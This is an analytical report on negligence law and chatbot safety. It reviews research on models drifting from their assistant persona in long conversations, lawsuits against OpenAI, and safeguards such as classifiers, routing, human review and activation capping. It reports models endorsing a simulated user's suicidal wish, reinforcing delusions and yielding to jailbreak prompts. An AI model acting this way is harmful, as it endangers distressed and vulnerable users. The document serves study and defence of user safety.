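Under the *Rowland* factors, a judge deciding whether a duty exists asks only whether a general kind of conduct is likely to cause harm. A jury deciding on breach asks what this particular defendant should have anticipated, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), a workplace injury case. A chatbot company might know any of three things:

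- that chatbots in general can drift, which helps to establish a duty of care
- that its own model drifts, which helps to show that releasing the model without a fix or a warning was careless
- that one user's conversation is going wrong, which a plaintiff needs in order to argue that the company should have intervened

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an influential asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. They had to keep up with scientific research and test their own products. By that standard, OpenAI could not escape liability by failing to read published research or to test its chatbot in long conversations.

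The industry knew something about drift before OpenAI's August 2025 statement. In February 2023, about a week after launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside its "designed tone". Two days later it limited each session to five turns. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-4, and Microsoft is now a defendant in the San Francisco cases. The replies journalists reported at the time were mostly hostile or romantic, so they did not show that a chatbot would encourage suicide. But they make it hard to argue that a change in a chatbot's behaviour over a long conversation was unforeseeable in 2025. By May 2026, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for several sectors, listed weakening safety among the known challenges and named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had discussed it publicly.

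### How the Assistant Axis study measured drift

The January 2026 study by Lu and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what happens inside a model. It covers Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three are open-weight, so anyone can download them and examine their internal activity.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, with five differently worded instructions per role, and asked the same 240 questions each time. That produced 1,200 replies per role. Another AI system picked out the replies that were in character, and the researchers averaged the numbers from a middle layer over those replies. They did the same for 1,200 replies in which the model behaved as its normal self. The axis is the difference between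 the two results:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the normal assistant − average activity across the other roles

The researchers scored each new reply by averaging its numbers in the same way and measuring how far the average lay along this direction. A high score means that the model's activity resembles its assistant character. The main difference between roles was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, and it also appeared in a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Other developers therefore have reason to expect something similar in their own models, although the study did not include the largest commercial ones.

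The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Other AI systems played the users, based on five invented people per area with 20 topics each. Humans read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. All three models drifted much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations than in coding and writing, so a company that tested only coding and writing would miss most of the drift. The pattern was the same whichever of three AI systems played the user.

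#### What predicts a model's position

The researchers used the content of the user's latest message to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

The strong link between message and position helps plaintiffs because it means a developer can list the kinds of message that draw a model away from its assistant character, including emotional disclosure, and test them before release. But the link between message and movement is weak, so OpenAI can argue that nobody could have forecast a sudden turn in one person's conversation. If the latest message matters most, a conversation could go wrong at any point, depending on what the user writes.

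#### How closely position tracks harm

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each model a role and an unrelated question, recorded its position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. They used 2,750 starting points and 440 harmful requests. Models further from the assistant character gave harmful answers more often, and those near the assistant end very rarely did. But the correlation was only moderate (r between 0.39 and 0.52), so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. For example, a model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but the model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

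Distance from the assistant character is therefore a warning sign, but a plaintiff could not prove a defect with it alone. An alarm based on it would go off in many harmless conversations, such as when a child asks for a ghost story. The harmful requests also came from a set designed to test jailbreaks, so the correlation does not show how often a model that has drifted will encourage a user's suicidal thoughts.

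The study does include one staged example of that. Llama 3.3 70B replied cautiously at first to a simulated user in distress, later claimed it had "never interacted with anyone like you before", and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Its position on the axis fell slowly throughout the conversation. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with activation capping, a technique that limits this movement, the model treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

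Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could track a model's position during live conversations. This requires access to the model's internal activity, which an operator that rents the model from another company usually lacks, so the developer may be the only party able to detect drift this way.

### Tests of newer models

Later tests cover many more models, and their results vary more. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions, where Lu and colleagues had found little. Its sessions were far longer than 15 turns, and one part of the study followed models for up to 1,500 steps. Among 23 models from ten organisations, some changed almost immediately, others changed after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Neither a model's family nor its use of step-by-step reasoning predicted how much it would drift, which suggests that a developer cannot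 learn how its new model will behave by looking at a rival's. The changes mainly affected tone and how a model described itself, so they are not evidence of danger to users.

#### Replaying real conversations

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closest to isolating the effect of a conversation's length. Using the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm, they gave newer models an excerpt ending in one of the user's messages and recorded each model's reply. They then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history.

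Because the user's latest message stayed the same, this is good evidence that the conversation history itself affects behaviour. The comparison isn't perfect, because only some conversations were long enough to supply 350 earlier messages. Each additional 100 messages raised relationship-like behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, by about six percentage points and delusional content by about four, and lowered discouragement of harm by about four. The researchers found no clear effect on flattery or on active help with harm.

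In the same study, GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first eight San Francisco suits, showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. A similar test before launch might have shown OpenAI that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 Turbo. However, most of the replayed conversations originally took place with GPT-4o, which may have made that model more likely to continue in the same way. OpenAI and Google helped fund the study, so neither can easily deny knowing about this kind of research.

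#### Simulated teenagers who push back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the 106 basic scenarios, and the researchers ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued it in different ways. In one copy the simulated teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager kept pressing.

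When the chatbot had no special instructions about teenagers, a teenager pressing it raised failures by 11.8 percentage points on giving mental health diagnoses and 11.9 points on helping with substance misuse. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. The copies of the conversation were identical up to that point, so the teenager's behaviour probably caused the difference. A developer can foresee that a distressed 15-year-old will sometimes argue with a refusal.

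However, much of what the researchers found was not drift. Without the special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria overall, with failure rates ranging from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When indirect signs of suicide risk appeared, the chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases. A chatbot that misses such a sign the first time it appears has not got worse, and its developer could find the fault with a short test.

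#### Products as the public uses them

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general-purpose chatbots. Many tests instead connect to a model through a programming interface (API), which leaves out the instructions and features that a company adds to its product. In this study, simulated users in suicidal crisis held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the products. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

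An AI judge counted an average of 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation with the companion apps and 5.0 with the general chatbots. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, close to the companion apps, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. The companion apps were much more likely to glorify suicide or move the user towards it when the user was already planning it than when the user was only thinking about it. But those were separate conversations, and a total for each conversation can't show whether a chatbot behaved worse at the end than at the start. The results help to show that an operator should have known its product was unsafe, but they are weaker evidence that it should have known the product's behaviour would worsen during a conversation.

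#### Tests that found little decline

Some models hold steady or improve as a conversation goes on. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose distress rose over 16 turns, and also gave half of them a delusional belief. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open-weight models. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more protective over time, pointing deluded users towards help 67% of the time at the first sign of mild distress and almost always by the eighth turn. How quickly the distress rose made no measurable difference to the average result.

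People who rated conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noticed a similar contrast between two generations of OpenAI models. One rater wrote that GPT-5's early replies mostly reinforced a delusion, while later ones redirected the user and suggested help. Another wrote that GPT-4o "continuously intensified the conspiracy". These comments describe individual conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the measured rates.

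OpenAI can use these results to argue that its current models are much safer. The families can answer that a 16-turn test was enough to separate safe models from unsafe ones, so a developer could have run something similar before release. A model that passes could still fail in longer conversations like those in the lawsuits.

### How much weight these tests can bear

AI systems played the users in all but the replayed conversations. A simulated teenager doesn't lose sleep, skip school or come back every night for months, and no teenagers checked whether the messages in Mock and colleagues' study sounded realistic. The real histories came from only 18 people, whom the researchers included because something had already gone wrong.

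AI systems also did most of the judging. The judge that Mock and colleagues used matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions concerned only whether a criterion applied. On the 58 replies it graded, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge in Moore and colleagues' study matched human annotators 77.9% of the time. For the test of companion apps, six experts approved the definitions that the judge applied, but their approval does not show that its verdicts were accurate. That judge was GPT-5.4, which may have favoured GPT-5.5 because OpenAI made both models.

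Research published in 2026 can suggest what a test would have found when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, but it cannot prove what OpenAI knew then. It is more directly relevant to later injuries, such as the death of the Habib family's son three months after the Assistant Axis study was published.

California judges can exclude expert opinion that rests on speculation, under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). OpenAI would probably object to an expert who used simulated conversations with Llama to draw conclusions about a real one with GPT-4o. Plaintiffs would have a much stronger case with OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, if any were long enough to reveal drift.

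### What OpenAI has published about its users and models

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one group.

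OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the shares had stayed at 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania, that would be about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week. The company can't reasonably argue that it had no reason to plan for suicidal users. But the estimates don't measure how often ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse.

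OpenAI also claimed "over 95% reliability" in long conversations in its October 2025 post. It tested this on a new set of long conversations based on real-world scenarios and chosen because a failure was likely. The accompanying chart covers users who ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A high score is reassuring evidence about how ChatGPT handles those requests, but it is little evidence about whether ChatGPT encourages isolation or feeds a delusion after several hundred messages.

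Other results in the post look worse for the company. On difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August 2025 version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. The 27% could help a plaintiff's case, but it doesn't represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, so low initial scores were to be expected. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

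In February 2026 OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%". It gave no starting rate, so the improvement could have been from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also called detecting gradually emerging risk "a difficult, long-term challenge". OpenAI could cite that description to argue that a reasonable company may still miss some cases.

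All these publications came after Adam Raine's death. The Raines' original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission in late April 2025 that it had not fully allowed for the way people's exchanges with ChatGPT "evolve over time". The admission was about an update to GPT-4o released two weeks after Adam died, so it isn't evidence that the company knew of a danger while he was alive. It does suggest that OpenAI had paid too little attention to long-term use, which a jury could treat as carelessness in itself.

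### Whether a company can tell that one conversation is going wrong

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that by September 2025 OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applies its safety rules more consistently. OpenAI can therefore hardly claim that it has no means of recognising distress in users, although this is different from recognising when the chatbot's own behaviour is worsening.

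The Raines allege that OpenAI could have recognised their son Adam's distress much earlier. Of the 377 messages that its systems allegedly flagged for self-harm content, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 and had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline", and that the two eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The family's argument depends on the combination of his age, his rising use and the growing number of warnings.

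OpenAI can use the same figures in its defence. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower. At 650 messages a day, 20 flags in a week would be fewer than one message in 200. The complaint cites OpenAI's claim to detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but a system can score individual messages accurately and still miss a person's decline over months. The alleged score of zero for Adam's last image suggests that the system did not take the earlier conversation into account. The family also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count may include referrals to a crisis line as well as harmful replies.

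It is unclear when the scores were produced. The Raines filed their complaint before OpenAI had to hand over internal records, and OpenAI lets outside programmers use its moderation tool, so the family's lawyers may have run Adam's messages through the tool after his death. The scores are evidence of what OpenAI knew if its systems recorded them at the time, and of what it could have found out if they did not.

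That may be enough for negligence. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on spilt milk, and the California Supreme Court let the jury infer from the lack of an inspection within a reasonable time that the shop should have known about the spill. The Raines could argue that OpenAI should likewise have checked for a pattern in the flags. But a shop owes its customers a duty to inspect the premises, and no court has decided that a chatbot company must inspect conversations.

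A system that detects distress may still not give a safer reply. When Aquilina and colleagues told models to assess the user first, the models rated distress as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns of delusional conversations. But in ordinary use, one of these models, OLMo-3-7B, pointed deluded users towards help in only 8.3% of final turns, compared with 37.2% for users without delusions.

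Mock and colleagues found a similar gap in the reasoning text that some chatbots generate before they reply. When the text mentioned a risk but did not include plans for every step that the researchers' criteria called for, 58% of the replies failed, which was not much better than the 66% that failed when the text did not mention the risk. When the text mentioned the risk and included plans for every step, 14% failed. If a company stores such text, a family might find a written note of the danger from hours before a death. A court would have to decide whether a note that no employee had read counts as the company's knowledge.

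Rare events are also difficult to detect without many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 weekly users, about 150 would show such signs. The detector would catch 135 of them but also flag nearly 1,000 other people, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot's next reply more careful, but not if it sends the police to someone's home.

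## Whether reasonable precautions exist, and what they cost

A developer that knows its chatbot's behaviour worsens during conversations breaches a duty of care only if it failed to take a precaution that a reasonably careful company would have taken. Whether such a company would have taken a precaution depends on how well the precaution works and how much it burdens the company and its users.

### The Hand formula

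The best-known way to make this comparison comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York, hit a tanker and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

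B < P × L

Hand held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, and so could not recover all its losses. But he added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company need not apply its strictest safeguards to a conversation about spreadsheets, but it has less excuse for omitting them once a user has written about suicide.

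Suppose longer tests and retraining would cost a developer $4 million per model and prevent, on average, one death for every two models released. American transport officials value preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the expected benefit would be about $6.5 million per model, and skipping the work would be negligent. If the work prevented only one death for every ten models, the expected benefit would be about $1.3 million, and skipping it would not be negligent. Nobody yet knows the real probability. But more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a tiny risk per person adds up to a large expected loss, while retraining the model costs about the same however many people use it.

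The burden of a precaution includes its effects on users as well as the company's spending. A jury can take into account that a precaution may block harmless conversations, involve reading private ones or alarm someone's family for no reason. Jurors also have to consider what a further precaution would have added to the company's existing safeguards. In California, the judge asks jurors what a reasonably careful company would have done, so they don't calculate anything, but the lawyers' evidence still has to cover the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it.

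### Showing that a safer design was possible

In product law, this comparison is part of the risk-benefit test, and the plaintiff usually points to another design the maker could have used. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, the plaintiff must prove that "a reasonable alternative design" existed, according to CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a teaching text. A model jury instruction from New Jersey Courts requires an alternative that was "practical, feasible, and safer overall". But under another instruction from New Jersey Courts, a company that claims nobody could have known of the danger, or that no feasible alternative existed, must prove it.

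California makes the company prove that its design's benefits outweigh its risks. Its courts have struggled to decide whether the plaintiff must first offer evidence of a feasible alternative design. A careful plaintiff's lawyer would offer it anyway, since jurors who hear of no alternative may decide the danger was unavoidable.

Justice Mathew Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.*, described a typical dispute over precautions. Falling lumber hit Ray Barker after he jumped from a loader that seemed to be tipping over. His expert said the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts replied that seat belts would have made the loader more dangerous, because an operator might have to get out quickly. OpenAI can similarly argue that cutting off suicidal users does not make a chatbot safer overall.

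The easiest alternative for the families to point to may be an older OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo. In Moore and colleagues' replayed chats, it showed delusional behaviour much less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI could hardly call GPT-4 Turbo infeasible, since the company was already selling it when GPT-4o launched. But OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o was faster and better at other tasks, and that the test was unfair because most of the replayed conversations were originally with GPT-4o.

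### Safeguards in use by late 2026

OpenAI has adopted most of the precautions that plaintiffs propose, many of them after Adam Raine's death.

| Precaution | Use in ChatGPT | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Training on risk that builds up over a conversation | Announced in May 2026 | Some unnecessary caution |
| Classifiers that block replies | In use by August 2025 | Blocked replies in harmless conversations |
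| Routing to a safer model | Since September 2025 | Losing the model they chose |
| Ending access | Bans for planning violence; crisis referrals for suicidal users | Losing someone to talk to |
| Break reminders | In use by August 2025 | A brief interruption |
| Age prediction | Since January 2026 | Identity checks for adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers |
| Parental alerts | Since September 2025 | Less privacy for teenagers |
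| Human review | Threats to others by August 2025; Trusted Contact alerts since May 2026 | Strangers reading private messages |

Other companies use some of the same measures. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that shows users of its chatbot, Claude, a banner with crisis resources when they appear to be at risk. Character Technologies went further and ended open-ended conversations for children, and in January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

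### Training on long conversations

A developer can train a model on conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually, and reward replies that take earlier messages into account. A question that looks ordinary on its own may mean something different after an hour of talk about hopelessness. In May 2026 OpenAI said it had worked with mental health experts to train ChatGPT in this way.

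OpenAI reported a 50% improvement for suicide and self-harm in long conversations, but only 16% for harm to others. It also tested GPT-5.5 Instant on dangers that became clear only across several conversations, where safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates for these figures, so its earlier results are more informative. According to The Decoder, a 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the share of suitable replies about suicide from 77% to 91% on OpenAI's tests. That is a large gain, but about one in eleven replies to these difficult messages still fell short.

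OpenAI uses what it calls safety summaries to carry warnings from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes short notes about serious risks, and ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal when they return to ask about something else.

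OpenAI found that everyday replies were about as good with the summaries as without them, and that users had no meaningful preference. This helps plaintiffs because it suggests that the burden on ordinary users is small. Training also avoids most of the privacy objections. A family whose relative died in 2025 would still have to show that the company could have done this work earlier.

### Classifiers and routing

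Training changes how a model tends to reply, but it can't guarantee any particular reply. A classifier adds a second check by scoring a message or draft reply for danger, and the company decides what score triggers a block. In August 2025 OpenAI said it used stronger blocking for minors and for people who had not logged in, though its classifiers still missed some serious content.

A separate classifier that reads only the chatbot's latest reply is unaffected by a long and intimate conversation, which can make the chatbot's own behaviour drift. But a reply such as "I'll always be here for you" may look harmless unless the classifier also reads the earlier messages, in which the user says she has stopped speaking to her family. A company can check both the latest reply alone and the whole conversation, though this requires more computing and produces more false alarms.

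When a classifier detects distress, the company can pass the conversation to a model that follows its safety rules more reliably. Moore and colleagues did not set out to test this, but their study provides some evidence that it would help. They gave different models the same conversation histories, much as a routing system would, and GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour less than a third as often as GPT-4o. A safer model can therefore behave much better even when it takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong.

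Routing works only if the classifier notices the problem, and users may resent the change of model. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that people complained about GPT-5's lack of warmth when it replaced GPT-4o, and that some grieved for a lost relationship. An abrupt change of manner could upset a distressed person. That risk is a reason to make the switch carefully, but only a weak reason to leave someone with a model that is reinforcing a delusion.

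### How many alerts would be wrong

Because so few users are in danger, most alerts would be false even from the detector in the earlier example, which catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, it would produce these results:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

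Only about 12% of the alerts are right, so the detector wrongly flags more than seven people for every one it correctly identifies. The people flagged by mistake might include a novelist, a nurse and a student writing about *Hamlet*.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the company does next. If ChatGPT replies more gently and mentions a helpline, the novelist loses a few seconds, but someone in danger may get help in time. That benefit to one person could easily outweigh a small annoyance to seven others.

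A call to the police, by contrast, can frighten or humiliate someone, reveal a private conversation to their family, and lead to a forced stay in hospital. Police in the United States have sometimes killed the person they came to check on. A visit might save someone who is about to die, but most people who write about suicide are not in immediate danger, so the benefit is uncertain even when the alert is right. A detector like this one could not justify automatic calls to the police.

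If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people who were not at risk, about 57% of its alerts would be correct. But developers usually reduce false alarms by raising the score needed to trigger an alert, which makes the detector miss more people who are at risk.

### Human review

A company can use trained staff to check what its software flags. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which may lead to a report to the police if other people are in danger.

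OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets adults nominate a friend or relative to be alerted about a serious self-harm concern, but only after a person has reviewed the case. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first tells the user that it may alert the person they nominated and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team then reviews the case. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, which may still be too slow in an emergency.

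Having people review every alert would be expensive. At the rate in the example, 900 million weekly users would produce about 10.2 million alerts a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. A second automated check could reduce the number of alerts they had to review. If it kept 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would receive alerts about 1,215 people at risk and about 500 others per million users. About 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct, and the company would need about 3,200 reviewers. But the two checks together would miss 285 people at risk per million users, compared with 150 for the first check alone, and the second check would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

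Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the stalking case in San Francisco, the woman alleges that software deactivated a dangerous man's account and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. Human review makes most sense where a false alarm would do serious harm. It would be a poor way to decide whether ChatGPT's next sentence should be gentler, because the user is waiting for a reply.

### Ending the conversation, resetting it or suggesting a break

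The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations about methods of suicide. According to Arshad, they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Ending a conversation ensures that the chatbot cannot write any more harmful replies in it.

If a chatbot ends the conversation, the user may feel rejected and can open another one or switch to another company's chatbot. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it instructed them not to use it if the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. OpenAI could cite that decision as evidence that careful companies disagree with the Raines. The family could reply that ChatGPT could have refused to discuss suicide methods and kept talking, which would have avoided both the danger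 of discussing them and the danger of cutting the user off.

A less drastic option is a reset, in which the chatbot continues but the company clears some or all of the earlier conversation from what the model reads. This should help with drift, since earlier messages influence later replies. But it also removes earlier warning signs from the user. If a suicide threat has been cleared, the chatbot may answer the next question as if nothing were wrong. The company would need to keep a record of the danger while discarding the intimate tone, which is roughly what OpenAI's safety summaries could do.

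In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) suggest that courts could limit how chatbots store and use memories, both within and between sessions. They reviewed nearly 100 court orders and settlements from various industries. Four of the eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, so plaintiffs may ask for the remedies they propose.

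Break reminders cost almost nothing, so even a small benefit would justify them, and several statutes already require them. But they don't change the chatbot's next reply, and people may learn to ignore them. Chapman and colleagues reject remedies that depend mainly on users' consent, because people who are often asked for consent stop considering the requests. Their evidence doesn't concern break reminders, but a lonely teenager who sees the same reminder every night could easily stop paying attention to it too.

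A default setting is more promising because it works without any action by the user. Most people leave default settings alone, and Chapman and colleagues say that few turn on protections that are off by default. They recommend giving children a version of a chatbot without human-like features by default. Some children would lose a style of conversation they enjoy, but the company would not have to judge each message.

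### Age prediction and parental alerts

Protections for children work only if the company knows which users are children. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and their stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the safer settings. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the mistake by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

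In August 2026, OpenAI went further and promised to place users in a teen version of ChatGPT automatically if its system judged them to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The teen version includes break reminders, and parents who link their accounts can receive alerts about serious risks, now including eating disorders.

For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched, and found serious gaps. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and receives some of its money from AI companies. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the same tests in more detail. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 messages from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school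 homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

Of the omissions the institute reported, the system's failure to act on a user's stated age looks the hardest to defend as reasonable. OpenAI could fairly say that a week is too short for the system to assess signals that develop over time, such as late-night use or the age of an account, but that does not explain why it ignored an explicit statement. Acting on such a statement would probably cost little, and an adult wrongly treated as a minor could reverse the mistake.

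Parental alerts also failed. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, in some cases for an hour, and no alert arrived. The testers received only four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Fowler reports that OpenAI later said its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but the testers saw failures well after that. If the alerts depend on a long history, they are better suited to detecting a gradual decline than a child's first mention of suicide.

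Some results got worse after the teen features launched. Among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often suggested talking to a trusted adult. The teen features may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed something else in those weeks. But a company that adds a safeguard needs to check that its other safeguards still work, and the institute ran such a check with a few thousand prompts.

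### Activation capping

All these measures either train the model in advance or respond to what it and the user have written. Activation capping instead works inside the model while it produces a reply. Lu and colleagues developed it to keep a model close to its normal assistant character.

If *h* is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer and *v* is the Assistant Axis, then ⟨h,v⟩ is the token's score along the axis. The developer chooses a minimum score, τ, and the model applies this formula:

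h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

For example, suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If the score is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2*v* to *h* and raises the score to 5. If the score is 7, the minimum is 0 and *h* stays the same. The cap therefore changes *h* only when the model has moved too far from the assistant end.

The researchers set the cap, τ, at the 25th percentile of scores from 912,000 sample replies, which is close to the model's average score when it behaves as an assistant. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

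They then tried 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful character. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing the models' overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is an impressive result for such a simple change, but it is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same prompts and benchmarks. Without capping, the prompts produced harmful replies at least 65% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful replies in about a quarter of cases or more.

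The replayed conversations more closely resemble those in the lawsuits. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen wrote, "I will be with you forever," and missed a possible reference to suicide. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen still offered emotional support but also encouraged the user to connect with other people. In another conversation, capping stopped Qwen from endorsing a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind.

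These are a handful of examples, and a real person would have responded to the gentler replies instead of repeating the original messages. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to help someone in crisis. Capping also restricts characters that users may want, such as a bard or a ghost, because they are far from the assistant persona. Some of the reported harm began in fiction, where an entertainment app might have to switch capping off.

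The study covers open-weight research models, and Lu and colleagues say that using such methods in commercial products is still an open challenge. OpenAI does not mention activation capping in its 2025 and 2026 descriptions of ChatGPT's safeguards. A plaintiff could offer the study as evidence that a safer design is technically possible, but would need an expert to show that the method works on the model in question. The study would be less useful in cases about deaths in 2025, because it came out in January 2026.

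### What other companies do

Defendants often argue that they took the same precautions as the rest of their industry. In *Barker*, the maker's experts said that no competing loader with a similar lifting height had stabilising arms, and that no transmission for that type of vehicle had a "park" position. Such evidence can show that a precaution was impractical, or only that the whole industry had neglected it.

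Hand dealt with this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. They had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still found the tugs at fault, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." He was more cautious in *Carroll Towing*, where he suggested that custom might decide whether an attendant had to stay on a barge overnight.

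California juries may consider custom in a negligence case, but it does not bind them. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach to design defects in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a case about a pickup truck sold without stability control as standard. Jurors may hear what competitors did if it helps them weigh the design's risks and benefits, but a common design can still be defective.

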